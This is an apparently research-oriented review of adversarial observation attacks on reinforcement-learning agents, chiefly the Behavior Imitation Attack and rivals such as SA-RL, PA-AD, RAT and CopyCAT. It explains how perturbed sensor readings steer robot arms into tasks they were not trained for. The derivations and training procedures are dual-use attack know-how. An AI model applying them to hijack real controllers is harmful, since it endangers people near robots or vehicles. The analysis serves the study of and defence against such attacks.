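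Even with a perfect target, the budget may be too small. For small ε, the attacker can shift one motor command by at most roughly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes in its row of J. If the victim's command is 0.8 in the closing direction and the target's is −0.6, the gap is 1.4, so with ε = 0.3 the absolute slopes must add up to about 4.7. If they add up to 2, the command falls only to 0.2, and the gripper still pushes in the closing direction. The other three commands depend on the same 39 coordinates, so a change that moves one command toward its target may move another away. Yamabe and colleagues found that the loss was still high in a number of states along a trajectory after the search had finished. Raising the budget from 0.3 to as much as 10, far outside the normal spread of the data, improved the attack on most tasks but not on opening a drawer.

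They say the attack does poorly because it treats each time step separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks myopic. A myopic attacker stops the victim from taking the best action now, whereas the strongest attacker may accept a harmless action now because it leads toward a state where the victim will do badly. The size of the gradient steps may also weaken the attack. Thirty steps of ε/30 add up to ε, so a coordinate can reach the edge of its range only if the gradient keeps the same sign for nearly all of them.

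Targeted PGD needs no preparation once the attacker has the target, but it is slow to run. On an Nvidia H100 processor, the search took 37 seconds per episode, or about 74 milliseconds per step if the episode ran the full 500 steps. At that speed, the attack could not keep up with a controller that acts more than 13 times a second.

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, do the slow part in advance. For each action a, their attacker computes one *mask* δₐ, a fixed pattern to add to whatever the victim sees, by maximising

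E[ log π(a | o + δₐ) ] − α‖δₐ‖₂, with no coordinate of δₐ larger than ε

The average runs over 10,000 observations o from the victim's ordinary play, and α controls how strongly the attacker favours faint masks. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour strong masks, but describes the term as a regulariser.) During the attack, the target policy picks an action at each step and the attacker adds the mask for that action, without any search. The attacker needs the victim's network only before the attack, to compute the gradient of log π with respect to the mask, and never has to overwrite anything inside the agent. For example, a DQN-type Atari agent chooses its action from the last four frames, and CopyCAT changes only the newest frame before the agent receives it.

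In the experiment, the victims were DQN agents and the target was an agent trained with Rainbow, in games such as Space Invaders and HERO where Rainbow scores much higher. A successful attack therefore raises the victim's score, which simply disrupting the victim's play would be unlikely to do. Hussenot and colleagues report that the attack can bring the victim's behaviour into line with the target's. At one setting, however, the victim chose the target's action 85 per cent of the time and its score still never reached the target's, because the remaining 15 per cent of its actions were enough to change the course of the game.

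Atari games have at most 18 actions, so CopyCAT needs at most 18 masks. The robot arm's action is four continuous numbers. If the attacker rounds each to one of ten levels, there are 10,000 possible actions, each with its own mask to optimise. With twenty levels, there are 160,000. Yamabe and colleagues say CopyCAT is hard to apply to large or continuous action spaces because it has to optimise so many masks. A fixed mask would probably also work poorly on a state of 39 numbers. Shifting the reported position of the handle by a constant amount makes the arm aim beside the handle, but the resulting motor command depends on where the gripper is.

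### Planning ahead with a reward

SA-RL is Sun and colleagues' name for the 2021 attack of Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacker learns to plan ahead by reinforcement learning and treats the victim as part of the environment. In this new environment, the attacker's "action" is the false state ŝ, and the probability of the next true state is

p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a)

The victim's policy appears in this formula, but the attacker never has to evaluate it, because running the victim on ŝ and observing the result produces a sample from p̂. Zhang and colleagues start from a proof that the best policy in the new environment is also the best perturbation policy against that victim. In practice, the attacker trains a neural network to approximate this policy. The network outputs a shift, and the attacker projects the shifted state back into the budget.

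The standard policy-gradient formula shows why this works without the victim's gradients:

∇J(ν) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log ν(ŝₜ|sₜ) ]

Gₜ is the discounted reward that the attacker collects from step t onward, and the attacker only has to differentiate its own network, ν. The attacker tries slightly different false states, measures the reward that follows, and makes the states that lead to more reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the states, the attacker does not need to see the victim's actions, but it still needs Gₜ to use the formula.

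Zhang and colleagues tested the original version of the learned attack, which uses the victim's reward reversed, on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated bodies that earn reward by running forward. A strong earlier attack made them stop, which cut their reward to less than a tenth of its usual level. The learned attack made them move backward, which gave them a large negative reward. Nobody had specified backward motion as a goal, but it lowered the victim's score more than anything else the attack found.

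An attacker who wants a specific behaviour, not just poor performance, can replace the reversed reward with a different one. Yamabe and colleagues prove that the result about the combined environment holds for any reward the attacker chooses. They used SA-RL this way against a victim trained to close a window, with Meta-World's own reward for opening it, and training the attack took 4.3 hours.

SA-RL is also hard to use with large observations, because the attacker's action is an entire observation. That is 39 numbers for the arm but 7,056 for an 84-by-84-pixel image, and Sun and colleagues argue that learning by trial and error becomes intractable at that size. They noticed that the victim's response often consists of far fewer numbers than its observation. In an Atari game, any false image can only change the probabilities of at most 18 actions.

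The paper's attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), divides the work accordingly. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities. An *actor*, which involves no learning, then finds a false observation within the budget that pushes them that way. Suppose the victim would go left, straight or right with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the director chooses to move probability from left to right, the actor might find a false image that changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The director only has to learn which changes in behaviour reduce the victim's long-term reward, not which pixels to change.

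The director chooses only a direction, not a distance, because the actor always pushes as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all the policies an attacker can force on a victim within a given budget, at least one of the most damaging lies on the outer boundary, where no further push in the same direction is possible. Always pushing to the limit therefore doesn't rule out the strongest attack, and with ideal learning PA-AD would find an attack as strong as SA-RL's.

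The gain in efficiency requires white-box access, because the actor has to read the victim's network. (Yamabe and colleagues label PA-AD black-box in one appendix table, but they class it as white-box in their main results, as do Sun and colleagues.) The director still needs a reward. An attacker could in principle run the actor on a surrogate and hope that the false observations transfer, but Sun and colleagues did not study this. For the arm, with its 39 numbers, splitting the work between director and actor only cut training from 4.3 hours to 3.6, and the actor has to run again at every step of the attack.

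### Preference labels instead of a reward

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, train a reward model on preference labels, each of which marks the better of two short clips. The model gives every state-action pair a score. If the scores add up to R₀ in the first clip and R₁ in the second, the model's estimate of the probability that the labeller prefers the first is

P = exp(R₀) / ( exp(R₀) + exp(R₁) )

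A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), then trains an *intention policy*, π_int, using the scores as rewards. This policy controls an arm directly, not through the victim, so it learns how an arm would act if it were free to do what the attacker wants.

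The intention policy becomes the target. The attacker trains the perturbation policy ν to minimise

L(ν) = E[ h(s) · KL( (π∘ν)(·|s) ‖ π_int(·|s) ) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the attacked victim and the intention policy choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The weight h(s) sets how much each state counts. It comes from another network, which the attacker trains to favour the states where a better match would most improve the victim's performance on the learned reward. The attacker trains all these parts at the same time. To reduce L, the attacker must know how the victim's actions change as ŝ changes, so the gradient has to pass through the victim's network. RAT therefore needs white-box access to the victim, although it uses labels instead of a reward function.

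Bai and colleagues tested RAT on SAC victims in two sets of eight Meta-World tasks. In the first set, the attacker wanted the arm to bring an object within 5 centimetres of a place other than its proper goal. In the second, the attacker wanted the arm to do the opposite of its trained task. The attack used 9,000 labels for each task in the first set and between 1,000 and 7,000 in the second, all supplied without error by a program. Such programs normally label a pair of clips by comparing their true rewards, so the experimenters had a reward function even though the attack did not receive it. A person who took ten seconds over each comparison would need 25 hours to produce 9,000 labels, and would get some of them wrong.

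For comparison, they trained SA-RL and PA-AD twice, once on a reward learned from the same number of labels and once on the true reward for the attacker's task. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged here over the eight tasks in each set.

| Attack | Guidance | Object to a chosen place | Opposite of the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | Preference labels | 85 | 91 |
| SA-RL | True reward | 63 | 24 |
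| SA-RL | Learned reward | 13 | 14 |
| PA-AD | True reward | 1 | 23 |
| PA-AD | Learned reward | 1 | 26 |
| Random noise | None | 0 | 1 |

RAT had the highest success rate on 14 of the 16 tasks. SA-RL with the true reward won the other two, both in the first set. It is surprising that labels beat the reward they approximate. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that a victim under a half-trained attack seldom comes near the desired behaviour, so the attacker learns little even from an accurate reward. They argue that the intention policy avoids this problem because it does not act through the victim and can give the attacker a target action in every state. When they removed it, success rates on four test tasks fell from 81–99 per cent to 0–22 per cent. Removing the weights h(s) had a much smaller effect. The largest loss was 11 points, and on one task the attack improved.

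The size of RAT's lead may be partly due to weak rivals. In Bai and colleagues' trials, SA-RL with the true reward made victims lock or unlock a door against their training only 8 per cent of the time. Yamabe and colleagues, who also used Meta-World's own success test, got 46 per cent for locking and 68 per cent for unlocking. Their victims had been trained with a different algorithm, PPO, and other settings may have differed too. They did not run RAT, so we can't tell from the two papers how it would have done on their victims.

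Lack of planning may not be the only reason targeted PGD fails, because RAT does well with little planning. RAT's loss also compares actions one state at a time, and it accounts for later consequences mainly through the weights, which turned out to matter little. Comparing the two attacks on the same victims, with the same budget and target policy, would help to settle this.

Preference labels are most attractive when no reward function is available for the desired behaviour. Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded data by predicting actions as part of a sequence. The attacks made a simulated cheetah run backward and do a push-up, and a two-legged walker balance on one foot and seem to dance with a leg raised. The evidence for these results is mainly pictures, which give little indication of how reliably the attack works.

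### What each attacker has to supply

Each of these five attacks needs the victim's network, a reward function, or both. SA-RL needs a reward but not the network. Targeted PGD, CopyCAT and RAT need the network but can run without a hand-written reward, and PA-AD needs both.

Without the victim's gradients, the attacker has to find by trial and error which false observation produces a given action, and each trial needs a score. A target policy alone does not provide this score, because it gives the right action for a state but does not measure how good the attacked victim's behaviour was as a whole.

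| Attack | Access to the victim's network | Source of the objective | Computation before the attack | Computation at each step of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD | White-box | Target policy that answers queries | None, given the target | 30 gradient updates |
| CopyCAT | White-box, read-only | Target policy that answers queries | One mask per action, fitted to 10,000 observations | One query to the target and one addition |
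| SA-RL | None, but runs the victim | Reward function | Reinforcement learning of the perturbation policy (4.3 hours) | One pass through the attacker's network |
| PA-AD | White-box | Reward function | Reinforcement learning of the director (3.6 hours) | One pass through the director and a search by the actor |
| RAT | White-box | 1,000 to 9,000 preference labels | Joint training of the reward model, intention policy, weights and perturbation policy | One pass through the attacker's network |

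## The Behavior Imitation Attack and how demonstrations replace a reward

The Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA) needs neither the victim's network nor a reward function. The attacker supplies demonstrations of the target behaviour, and a discriminator turns them into a reward for training the perturbation policy. Yamabe, Fukuchi and colleagues first described the method as the State-Adversarial Imitation Attack in *Behavior-Targeted Attack on Reinforcement Learning with Limited Access to Victim’s Policy* (2024). The 2026 version renamed it BIA, derived it differently and added a defence.

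### What counts as a close match

The attacker wants the attacked victim, π∘ν, to behave like the target policy π_tgt. The most direct way to write this is to compare their actions in every state:

choose ν to minimise d( (π∘ν)(·|s), π_tgt(·|s) ) for every state s

Here d is any distance between probability distributions. This objective has two drawbacks. First, the attacker has only a few recorded episodes of the target's behaviour, so it doesn't know the target's action in most states. Second, because the attacker can choose ν separately for each state, the best solution is as myopic as targeted PGD.

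The attack therefore compares behaviour over whole episodes, using the *occupancy measure*

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

This is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. A robot arm that opens windows has high values for state-action pairs in which the gripper is beside the handle and the action pulls the window open, while an arm that waves in the air has high values for other pairs.

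Demonstrations can stand in for a reward because a policy's expected return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure. For any reward function r, the expected return is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return. If the attacked victim matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure, it will score as well as the demonstrator at opening the window, even if nobody has written a reward function for that task. The attacker therefore chooses ν to make ρ_{π∘ν} as close as possible to ρ_tgt.

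A few recordings give only a rough estimate of ρ_tgt. Eight episodes of the window task contain at most 4,000 state-action pairs, and the arm will almost never return to a state with exactly the same 39 numbers. Ho and Ermon point out that matching such data exactly would rule out every pair missing from the recordings. A discriminator network is less strict because it rates similar pairs similarly.

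### Why existing imitation methods do not fit

Behaviour cloning would train the composite policy to give the recorded actions a high probability, by minimising −log (π∘ν)(a|s) over the demonstrations. Suppose the attacker's network has parameters θ and outputs a single false state ŝ. The gradient of this loss is then

−(∂ŝ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_ŝ log π(a|ŝ)

The attacker can compute the first factor from its own network. The second factor is the direction in which to change the false state so that the victim becomes more likely to take the recorded action, and computing it requires a gradient through the victim. Choosing ŝ at random does not solve the problem, because the attacker would then need the probability of the recorded action under each false state, which it does not know if it sees only the action the victim takes.

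Plain supervised learning on false states is impossible too, because the recordings contain no examples of them. They include the gripper's position and the motor command that opened the window, but not the false position that would have made a window-closing victim send that command.

Standard GAIL has the same difficulty. Each update adjusts the learner's policy to make well-rated actions more likely, which requires the gradient of the log-probability of those actions. Here the learner is the composite policy, and half of it is a frozen network that the attacker cannot read. Yamabe and colleagues avoid this problem by changing what counts as the learner's action.

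### From a divergence to a reward

Their argument, Theorem 5.1 in the 2026 version, has three steps. The first is to measure the distance between the two occupancy measures with a discriminator D, which rates how likely a state-action pair is to come from the attacked victim:

max over D of E_{π∘ν}[ log D(s,a) ] + E_tgt[ log(1 − D(s,a)) ]

Up to a constant, this maximum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two measures are equal. (The theorem covers other divergences that can be written in a similar way.) The best possible discriminator is

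D*(s,a) = ρ_{π∘ν}(s,a) / ( ρ_{π∘ν}(s,a) + ρ_tgt(s,a) )

so a rating of 0.9 means that the attacked victim produces the pair nine times as often as the demonstrator does.

Next, hold D* fixed. The second term then no longer depends on ν, and the attacker only has to make the first one small. Minimising E_{π∘ν}[log D*] is the same as maximising

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( −log D*(sₜ,aₜ) ) ]

This is an ordinary expected return in which the reward at each step is −log D*.

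The last step uses the combined environment from SA-RL, in which the attacker's action is the false state ŝ and the victim is part of the dynamics. A reward in that environment has to depend on ŝ, whereas −log D* depends on the victim's action a. The two are linked by an average:

R̂(s,ŝ,s′) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a) r(s,a) / Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a), with r(s,a) = −log D*(s,a)

As with SA-RL, the attacker doesn't have to evaluate this formula. It computes −log D* for each action the victim takes, and over many runs these values approach the average in the formula.

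Suppose D* is 0.9 for pushing the window shut and 0.1 for pulling it open, which gives rewards of 0.11 and 2.30. In one false state, the victim pushes with probability 0.75 and pulls with probability 0.25, so the attacker's average reward is 0.65. In another false state, the two actions are equally likely, so the average is 1.20. After enough attempts, a reinforcement-learning algorithm will favour the second false state, although the attacker has never seen either state's probabilities.

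The proof also has to keep the attacker within its budget, so it assigns a penalty C to any false state outside B(s), large enough that the best possible future rewards cannot make up for it. If rewards lie between 0.11 and 2.30 and γ is 0.99, C has to be below about −217. In practice, the attacker can clip the false state to the budget, as SA-RL does, so the penalty is unnecessary.

After these three steps, the attacker can train ν with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, without gradients from the victim. The attacker could also replace the discriminator with another imitation method that produces a reward. The 2024 experiments used two such methods, DAC when the attacker saw the victim's actions and OPOLO when it did not.

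The 2024 derivation was less direct and used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function from demonstrations. The attacker would look for a cost function under which the target does better than any behaviour the attack can induce, then train ν to keep that cost low. This would require a complete reinforcement-learning run every time the cost function changes. Ho and Ermon had already shown that, for ordinary imitation, the two stages reduce to a single problem of matching occupancy measures. Yamabe and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a fixed victim with a trainable perturbation policy in front of it.

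### A discriminator that depends on the answer

The second step of the theorem's proof holds D* fixed while looking for the best ν, even though D* depends on how the attacked victim behaves, and therefore on ν. This is valid if ν and D* form a *saddle point*, where neither the perturbation policy nor the discriminator can do better while the other stays fixed. Otherwise, the best response to a fixed discriminator may be a poor attack.

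Training can cycle forever, even in a task with a single decision. This can happen if the demonstrator goes left half the time and right half the time, but the attacker can only make the victim always go left or always go right. When the victim always goes left, the ideal discriminator outputs 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for left and 0 for right. The reward is then 0.41 for going left and unbounded for going right, so the attacker's best response is to switch to always going right. The discriminator then adapts, and the attacker should switch back.

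If the attacker can mix the two options, the problem disappears. A victim that goes left half the time matches the demonstrations, so the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both directions and the attacker gains nothing by changing.

An appendix to the 2026 paper proves that a saddle point exists when the attainable occupancy measures and the cost functions each form a compact convex set. Roughly, such a set is bounded and includes its edges and every mixture of its members. The behaviours an attacker can induce form such a set if ν can be any rule, because ν can then mix false observations in any proportion.

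Neural networks do not have this property, because a network that can produce each of two behaviours may have no parameter setting that produces their average. For instance, a common kind of policy network outputs one bell-shaped distribution for each state, so it cannot choose evenly between two false states that lie far apart. The guarantee therefore applies to an idealised attacker, and experiments must test whether the real one finds a good attack.

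The left-right task also reveals a smaller gap. At the saddle point, both directions earn the same reward of 0.69, so a victim that always goes left scores as well against the frozen discriminator as one that mixes correctly, and so do many other wrong policies. Ho and Ermon's proof rules this out with an extra term that rewards randomness in the policy and makes the solution unique, but Yamabe and colleagues leave that term out. Even an ideal attacker who knew D* in advance therefore could not reliably carry out the attack by fixing D* and training ν to the end.

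The actual algorithm retrains the discriminator throughout, so if the victim drifted toward always going left, going left would soon become less rewarding.

### The training loop

In the GAIL version, the attacker and the discriminator take turns at

min over ν, max over D of E_{π∘ν}[ log D(s,a) ] + E_tgt[ log(1 − D(s,a)) ]

Each round starts with a batch of runs of the real victim. At every step the attacker reads the true state s, draws a false state ŝ from ν(·|s), shows it to the victim, and records the victim's action a. The attacker then passes the pair (s,a) to the discriminator, which therefore evaluates the action in the true state, regardless of the false state the victim was shown.

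The attacker then updates the discriminator so that its ratings rise for pairs from the attacked victim and fall for pairs from the demonstrations. The formula has a plus sign where the algorithm printed in the 2026 paper has a minus. With a minus, the update would raise the ratings of both kinds of pair towards 1, and the reward would vanish everywhere. The formula in the paper's main text and Ho and Ermon's original algorithm both have the plus.

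The new ratings provide the rewards:

| Discriminator's rating D | Meaning | Reward, −log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Nine times as common under attack as in the demonstrations | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | Equally common in both | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | Nine times as common in the demonstrations | 2.30 |

Finally, the attacker uses these rewards to update ν by reinforcement learning, and the next round begins with fresh runs of the victim.

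This reward is always positive, so if an episode can end early, for example because a walking robot falls over, the attacker gains by prolonging it, whatever the demonstrations show. DAC was designed partly to remove this bias.

Training also depends on keeping the two networks in balance. If the discriminator learns too quickly, it can tell every attacked step from the demonstrations. Ratings of 0.99 and 0.999 then give rewards of 0.01 and 0.001, so the attacker can barely tell which false states were better. If the discriminator learns too slowly, the ratings stay near 0.5 and are just as uninformative. Yamabe and colleagues found that the attack became much weaker when the networks were out of balance, and they searched over five learning rates for the perturbation policy and six for the discriminator. Both networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Training took 6.2 hours,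 compared with 4.3 for SA-RL, which has no discriminator to train. Once trained, the attack needs only one pass through the attacker's network at each step.

### A victim on a line

A simple example shows what this procedure can and cannot achieve. The victim's state is its position on a line. If it observes a negative position, it steps 0.1 to the right, and otherwise it steps 0.1 to the left. Starting from 0.05, it keeps stepping back and forth across zero.

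The attacker has a budget of 0.3 and demonstrations of a walker that starts at 0.05 and steps right every time, reaching 1.05 after ten steps. To make the victim step right, the attacker has to show it a negative position, which is possible only while the true position is below 0.3. This works at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, where the attacker can still report −0.05. The victim then reaches 0.35, where the lowest position the attacker can report is 0.05, and it steps left. Because the budget sets this limit, changing the demonstrations or the discriminator, or training for longer, can't get the victim past 0.35.

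Suppose that the attacker always pushes as far right as it can. In ten steps the victim goes out to 0.35 and then alternates between 0.35 and 0.25. An ideal discriminator would give these ratings:

| Position and step | Share of the attacked victim's steps | Share of the demonstrator's steps | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, right | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.15, right | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
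| 0.25, right | 40% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.35, left | 40% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Each position from 0.35 to 0.95, right | 0% | 10% | 0 | No upper limit |

The largest rewards are for steps that the attacker cannot produce. A real discriminator has to generalise between neighbouring positions, so it may give a misleading signal of how close the attacker is to producing those steps.

The table also shows that the attacker can imitate the demonstrations better by letting the victim walk back from 0.35 to 0.05 and then driving it out again than by pushing it as far right as possible. Holding the victim near 0.35 makes it take the step from 0.25 far too often, so the reward for that step is low. With the back-and-forth pattern, the victim takes the steps from 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 twice each in ten steps. If steps to the left earn nothing, the ratings in the table give this pattern a total reward of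 3.2, compared with 2.3 for holding the victim near 0.35. The back-and-forth pattern is still the better match after the discriminator has adapted. Its divergence from the demonstrations is 0.81, compared with 0.86 for holding the victim near 0.35, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1.39 for no overlap.

An attacker who wanted the victim as far to the right as possible would prefer the first pattern, and a reward for distance would have produced it. The demonstrations record how often the walker was in each place and what it did there, but not that the goal was to get to the right. This makes no difference when a perfect match is possible, because matching the behaviour also achieves the goal. But when the budget rules out a perfect match, the closest imitation can differ from the most useful attack.

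### Judging transitions instead of actions

For an attacker with no-box access, who sees the victim's positions but not its steps, the discriminator judges pairs of successive states:

min over ν, max over D of E_{π∘ν}[ log D(s,s′) ] + E_tgt[ log(1 − D(s,s′)) ]

The reward becomes −log D(s,s′), and the rest of the training loop does not change.

For the victim on the line, hiding the actions costs the attacker nothing. A move from 0.25 to 0.35 can only be a step to the right, so every row of the table keeps its rating if the next position replaces the step. The same reasoning applies much more generally. For two policies in the same environment, and with the KL divergence as the measure of distance,

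KL(state-action pairs) = KL(state transitions) + KL(actions, given the transitions)

The last term, the *inverse dynamics disagreement*, measures how much the two policies differ in the actions that produce the same transitions. A learner that doesn't see actions misses this information. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) proves that the term approaches zero for robots with deterministic dynamics, under an assumption about the controlled system. Learning from states alone should then work as well as learning with actions.

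The term can be larger when several actions have the same effect. In small grid worlds, *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) found that the term grew with the number of action choices. This kind of disagreement is usually harmless to an attacker, because if two motor commands move the arm in exactly the same way, it does not matter which one the victim sends. A discriminator that receives actions might penalise the attacker for this harmless difference, while one that receives only states would not.

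Noise is a more serious problem. Suppose each step on the line also includes a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If left and right steps are equally common, an observed move of 0.1 to the right came from a right step with a probability of 88 per cent. If the victim has not moved, the odds are even. A single transition is therefore only weak evidence of the victim's choice. The attacker can still detect the effect of the false observations from the average direction of movement, but needs more runs to do so and more demonstrations for comparison.

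In their 2024 derivation of this version, Yamabe and colleagues treat the demonstrations as if some ideal perturbation policy ν_tgt had produced them by acting on the victim, so that π∘ν_tgt equals π_tgt. The attack then becomes ordinary imitation learning from states, in an environment where the learner's action is to choose a false observation. The line example violates this assumption, because no perturbation within the budget makes the victim step right from 0.35, and so no such ν_tgt exists. Training does not need the assumption, since the attacker can reduce the divergence whether or not it can reach zero. But the attacker cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the victim can be made to reproduce them.

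### What the attacker still needs

The attack needs neither the victim's network nor a reward function, but it still has several demanding requirements. The largest is victim-in-the-loop training, which Fan and colleagues single out as the attack's remaining dependence on the victim. Every round needs new runs of the victim on the latest false observations, because the discriminator must compare the demonstrations with the victim's current behavior. In the 2024 experiments, the attacker trained for a million steps, or 2,000 full episodes of the window task. A real arm that acts ten times a second would need almost 28 hours of continuous movement, plus the time to reset the window after each episode.

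The attack needs so much interaction with the environment because it uses GAIL. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needs few demonstrations but about as much interaction as it took to train their experts from a reward. The attack is therefore most plausible for someone who can run a copy of the victim but can't inspect its network, such as a buyer of the same robot with a locked controller, or someone who can run that controller in a simulator.

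The attacker must also control the victim's observations, both during training and at every step of the attack. The perturbation policy takes the true state as its input, so the attacker has to obtain the sensor readings, compute the false ones and deliver them before the victim acts. Yamabe and colleagues say in their conference slides that for a self-driving car, this would mean attacking its cameras or its LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. In the mathematical model, the attacker can set each number freely within the budget. In the window task, some of the 39 numbers repeat the measurements from the moment before, but they don't have to match what the attacker showed the victim then. Someone who tampers with a physical sensor may have less freedom.

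The demonstrations have to show the wanted behaviour in the same coordinates in which the attacker observes the victim. In the experiments, they came from agents trained by reinforcement learning on the attacker's task, with Meta-World's own reward functions. The attack itself never received those rewards. Demonstrations recorded by remote control would not need a reward function, but they would probably be slower and less consistent than those of a trained agent.

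A reward may also have helped with the tuning. The 2026 paper describes selecting the models with the highest attack reward, in a passage that seems to cover both this attack and SA-RL. An attacker without a reward function would need another way to choose among the 30 combinations of learning rates. If the goal were to open a window, the attacker could count how often each trained attack got it open. For behaviour where success is hard to define, someone would have to watch the results and judge which looked most like the recordings.

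## What the Behavior Imitation Attack achieved and where it failed

Yamabe and colleagues tested BIA mainly by trying to make robot arms do the opposite of what they had learned. They used ten Meta-World tasks in five pairs: closing and opening a window, closing and opening a drawer, turning a tap off and on, pressing a handle down and pulling it up, and locking and unlocking a door. For each task, the victim was an arm trained with PPO on the other task in the pair, so when the attacker wanted the window closed, the victim had learned to open it.

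The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of an arm fully trained on the attacker's task, and could shift each of the 39 standardised coordinates by up to 0.3. BIA used DAC in its black-box version and OPOLO in its no-box version. Targeted PGD, PA-AD and SA-RL had the same limit on shifts, but also had access to the victim's network, a reward function or both.

The table gives the average attack reward over 50 episodes, with the success rate in brackets. The last row gives the averages across the ten tasks.

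| Attacker's task | Demonstrator | BIA, black-box | BIA, no-box | SA-RL | PA-AD | Targeted PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 3,962 (72%) | 4,036 (74%) | 4,505 (100%) | 4,255 (82%) | 1,666 (8%) | 947 (0%) |
| Open window | 4,508 | 566 (12%) | 557 (6%) | 506 (6%) | 493 (2%) | 515 (8%) | 322 (0%) |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 4,760 (100%) | 4,626 (100%) | 4,658 (100%) | 3,768 (68%) | 2,891 (68%) | 1,069 (22%) |
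| Open drawer | 4,713 | 1,556 (0%) | 1,445 (0%) | 1,499 (0%) | 1,607 (0%) | 953 (0%) | 841 (0%) |
| Turn tap off | 4,754 | 3,316 (68%) | 3,041 (60%) | 3,409 (68%) | 1,241 (4%) | 1,092 (0%) | 897 (0%) |
| Turn tap on | 4,544 | 3,031 (12%) | 2,718 (8%) | 1,448 (0%) | 1,420 (0%) | 2,541 (0%) | 1,372 (0%) |
| Press handle down | 4,546 | 4,631 (100%) | 4,627 (100%) | 4,625 (98%) | 4,726 (100%) | 1,994 (16%) | 1,865 (2%) |
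| Pull handle up | 4,442 | 4,268 (100%) | 4,193 (100%) | 3,617 (92%) | 2,065 (70%) | 2,198 (6%) | 1,426 (0%) |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 2,043 (50%) | 1,906 (42%) | 1,937 (46%) | 763 (4%) | 640 (4%) | 589 (0%) |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 3,336 (64%) | 3,123 (62%) | 3,421 (68%) | 3,295 (62%) | 531 (0%) | 391 (0%) |
| Average | 4,545 | 3,147 (58%) | 3,027 (55%) | 2,963 (58%) | 2,363 (39%) | 1,502 (11%) | 972 (2%) |

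On average, the recordings worked as well as a hand-written reward function. Black-box BIA and SA-RL each made the victim complete the attacker's task in 289 of 500 episodes. Results differed on individual tasks, with the victim closing the window in all 50 episodes under SA-RL and in 36 under BIA. It pulled the handle up in all 50 episodes under BIA and in 46 under SA-RL, whose average score on that task was 651 points lower.

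Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. For opening the window, BIA's 12 per cent is six successes in 50 episodes, and SA-RL's 6 per cent is three. When an attack works about half the time, chance alone can shift its success rate over 50 episodes by 14 percentage points either way, so 50 per cent against 46 for locking the door is effectively a tie.

The 50 episodes show how much results vary between episodes, but not how much they would vary if the attacker trained again. Yamabe and colleagues also kept only the best models, which gave BIA, with 30 combinations of learning rates, more chances of a lucky run than SA-RL, with 16.

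### Points without success

When the attacker wanted the drawer open, BIA earned 1,556 points but never succeeded. The reward includes points for partial progress, so *Meta-World* defines success separately, usually as bringing the object within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres.

An average of 1,556 points over 500 steps is about 3 out of a possible 10 per step. An arm could score that by hovering near the handle in every episode, or by opening the drawer as well as the demonstrator does in one episode out of three and scoring nothing in the other two. An attacker would much prefer the second outcome, but the average score is the same. The score should also be compared with 841 points rather than zero, because random noise earned that much without ever opening the drawer.

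Comparing scores between tasks is even riskier. BIA scored 3,031 points for turning the tap on, with a 12 per cent success rate, but only 2,043 for locking the door, with a 50 per cent success rate. Within the tap task, targeted PGD scored 1,093 points more than SA-RL, although neither attack ever succeeded.

The success rate also has limits. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) explains that the original Meta-World counts an episode as a success if the object reaches its goal at any point, so an arm that opens a window and then lets it slide shut still succeeds. The success rate also does not measure speed. Targeted PGD and PA-AD both closed the drawer in 68 per cent of episodes, but PA-AD scored 877 points more. An attacker who needs the drawer to stay shut, or to shut quickly, would want both figures.

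Yamabe and colleagues say that the success rates follow the same trend as the scores. The overall order of the attacks is the same on both measures, but one failure is clear only from the success rates. They name opening the window, opening the drawer and locking the door as the tasks where every attack did relatively poorly. Judged by success rate, turning the tap on belongs on that list more than locking the door does.

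### Why some tasks resisted every attack

Yamabe and colleagues attribute the failures to how much the victim's behaviour differs from the target policy's. If the two share few states and actions, the attacker has few ways to make the victim imitate the target policy.

A rough check using the paired tasks suggests that the distance between the policies is not the only thing that affects the outcome. BIA closed the window in 72 per cent of episodes but opened it in 12 per cent, and it closed the drawer every time but never opened it. The published scores suggest that the same ten trained arms served as both victims and demonstrators, so each pair involves the same two policies with their roles swapped. If distance alone decided the outcome, the attack should be about equally hard in both directions. The distance may differ somewhat between directions, because an arm that has to open a window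 starts with it shut, but this probably does not fully explain such large differences.

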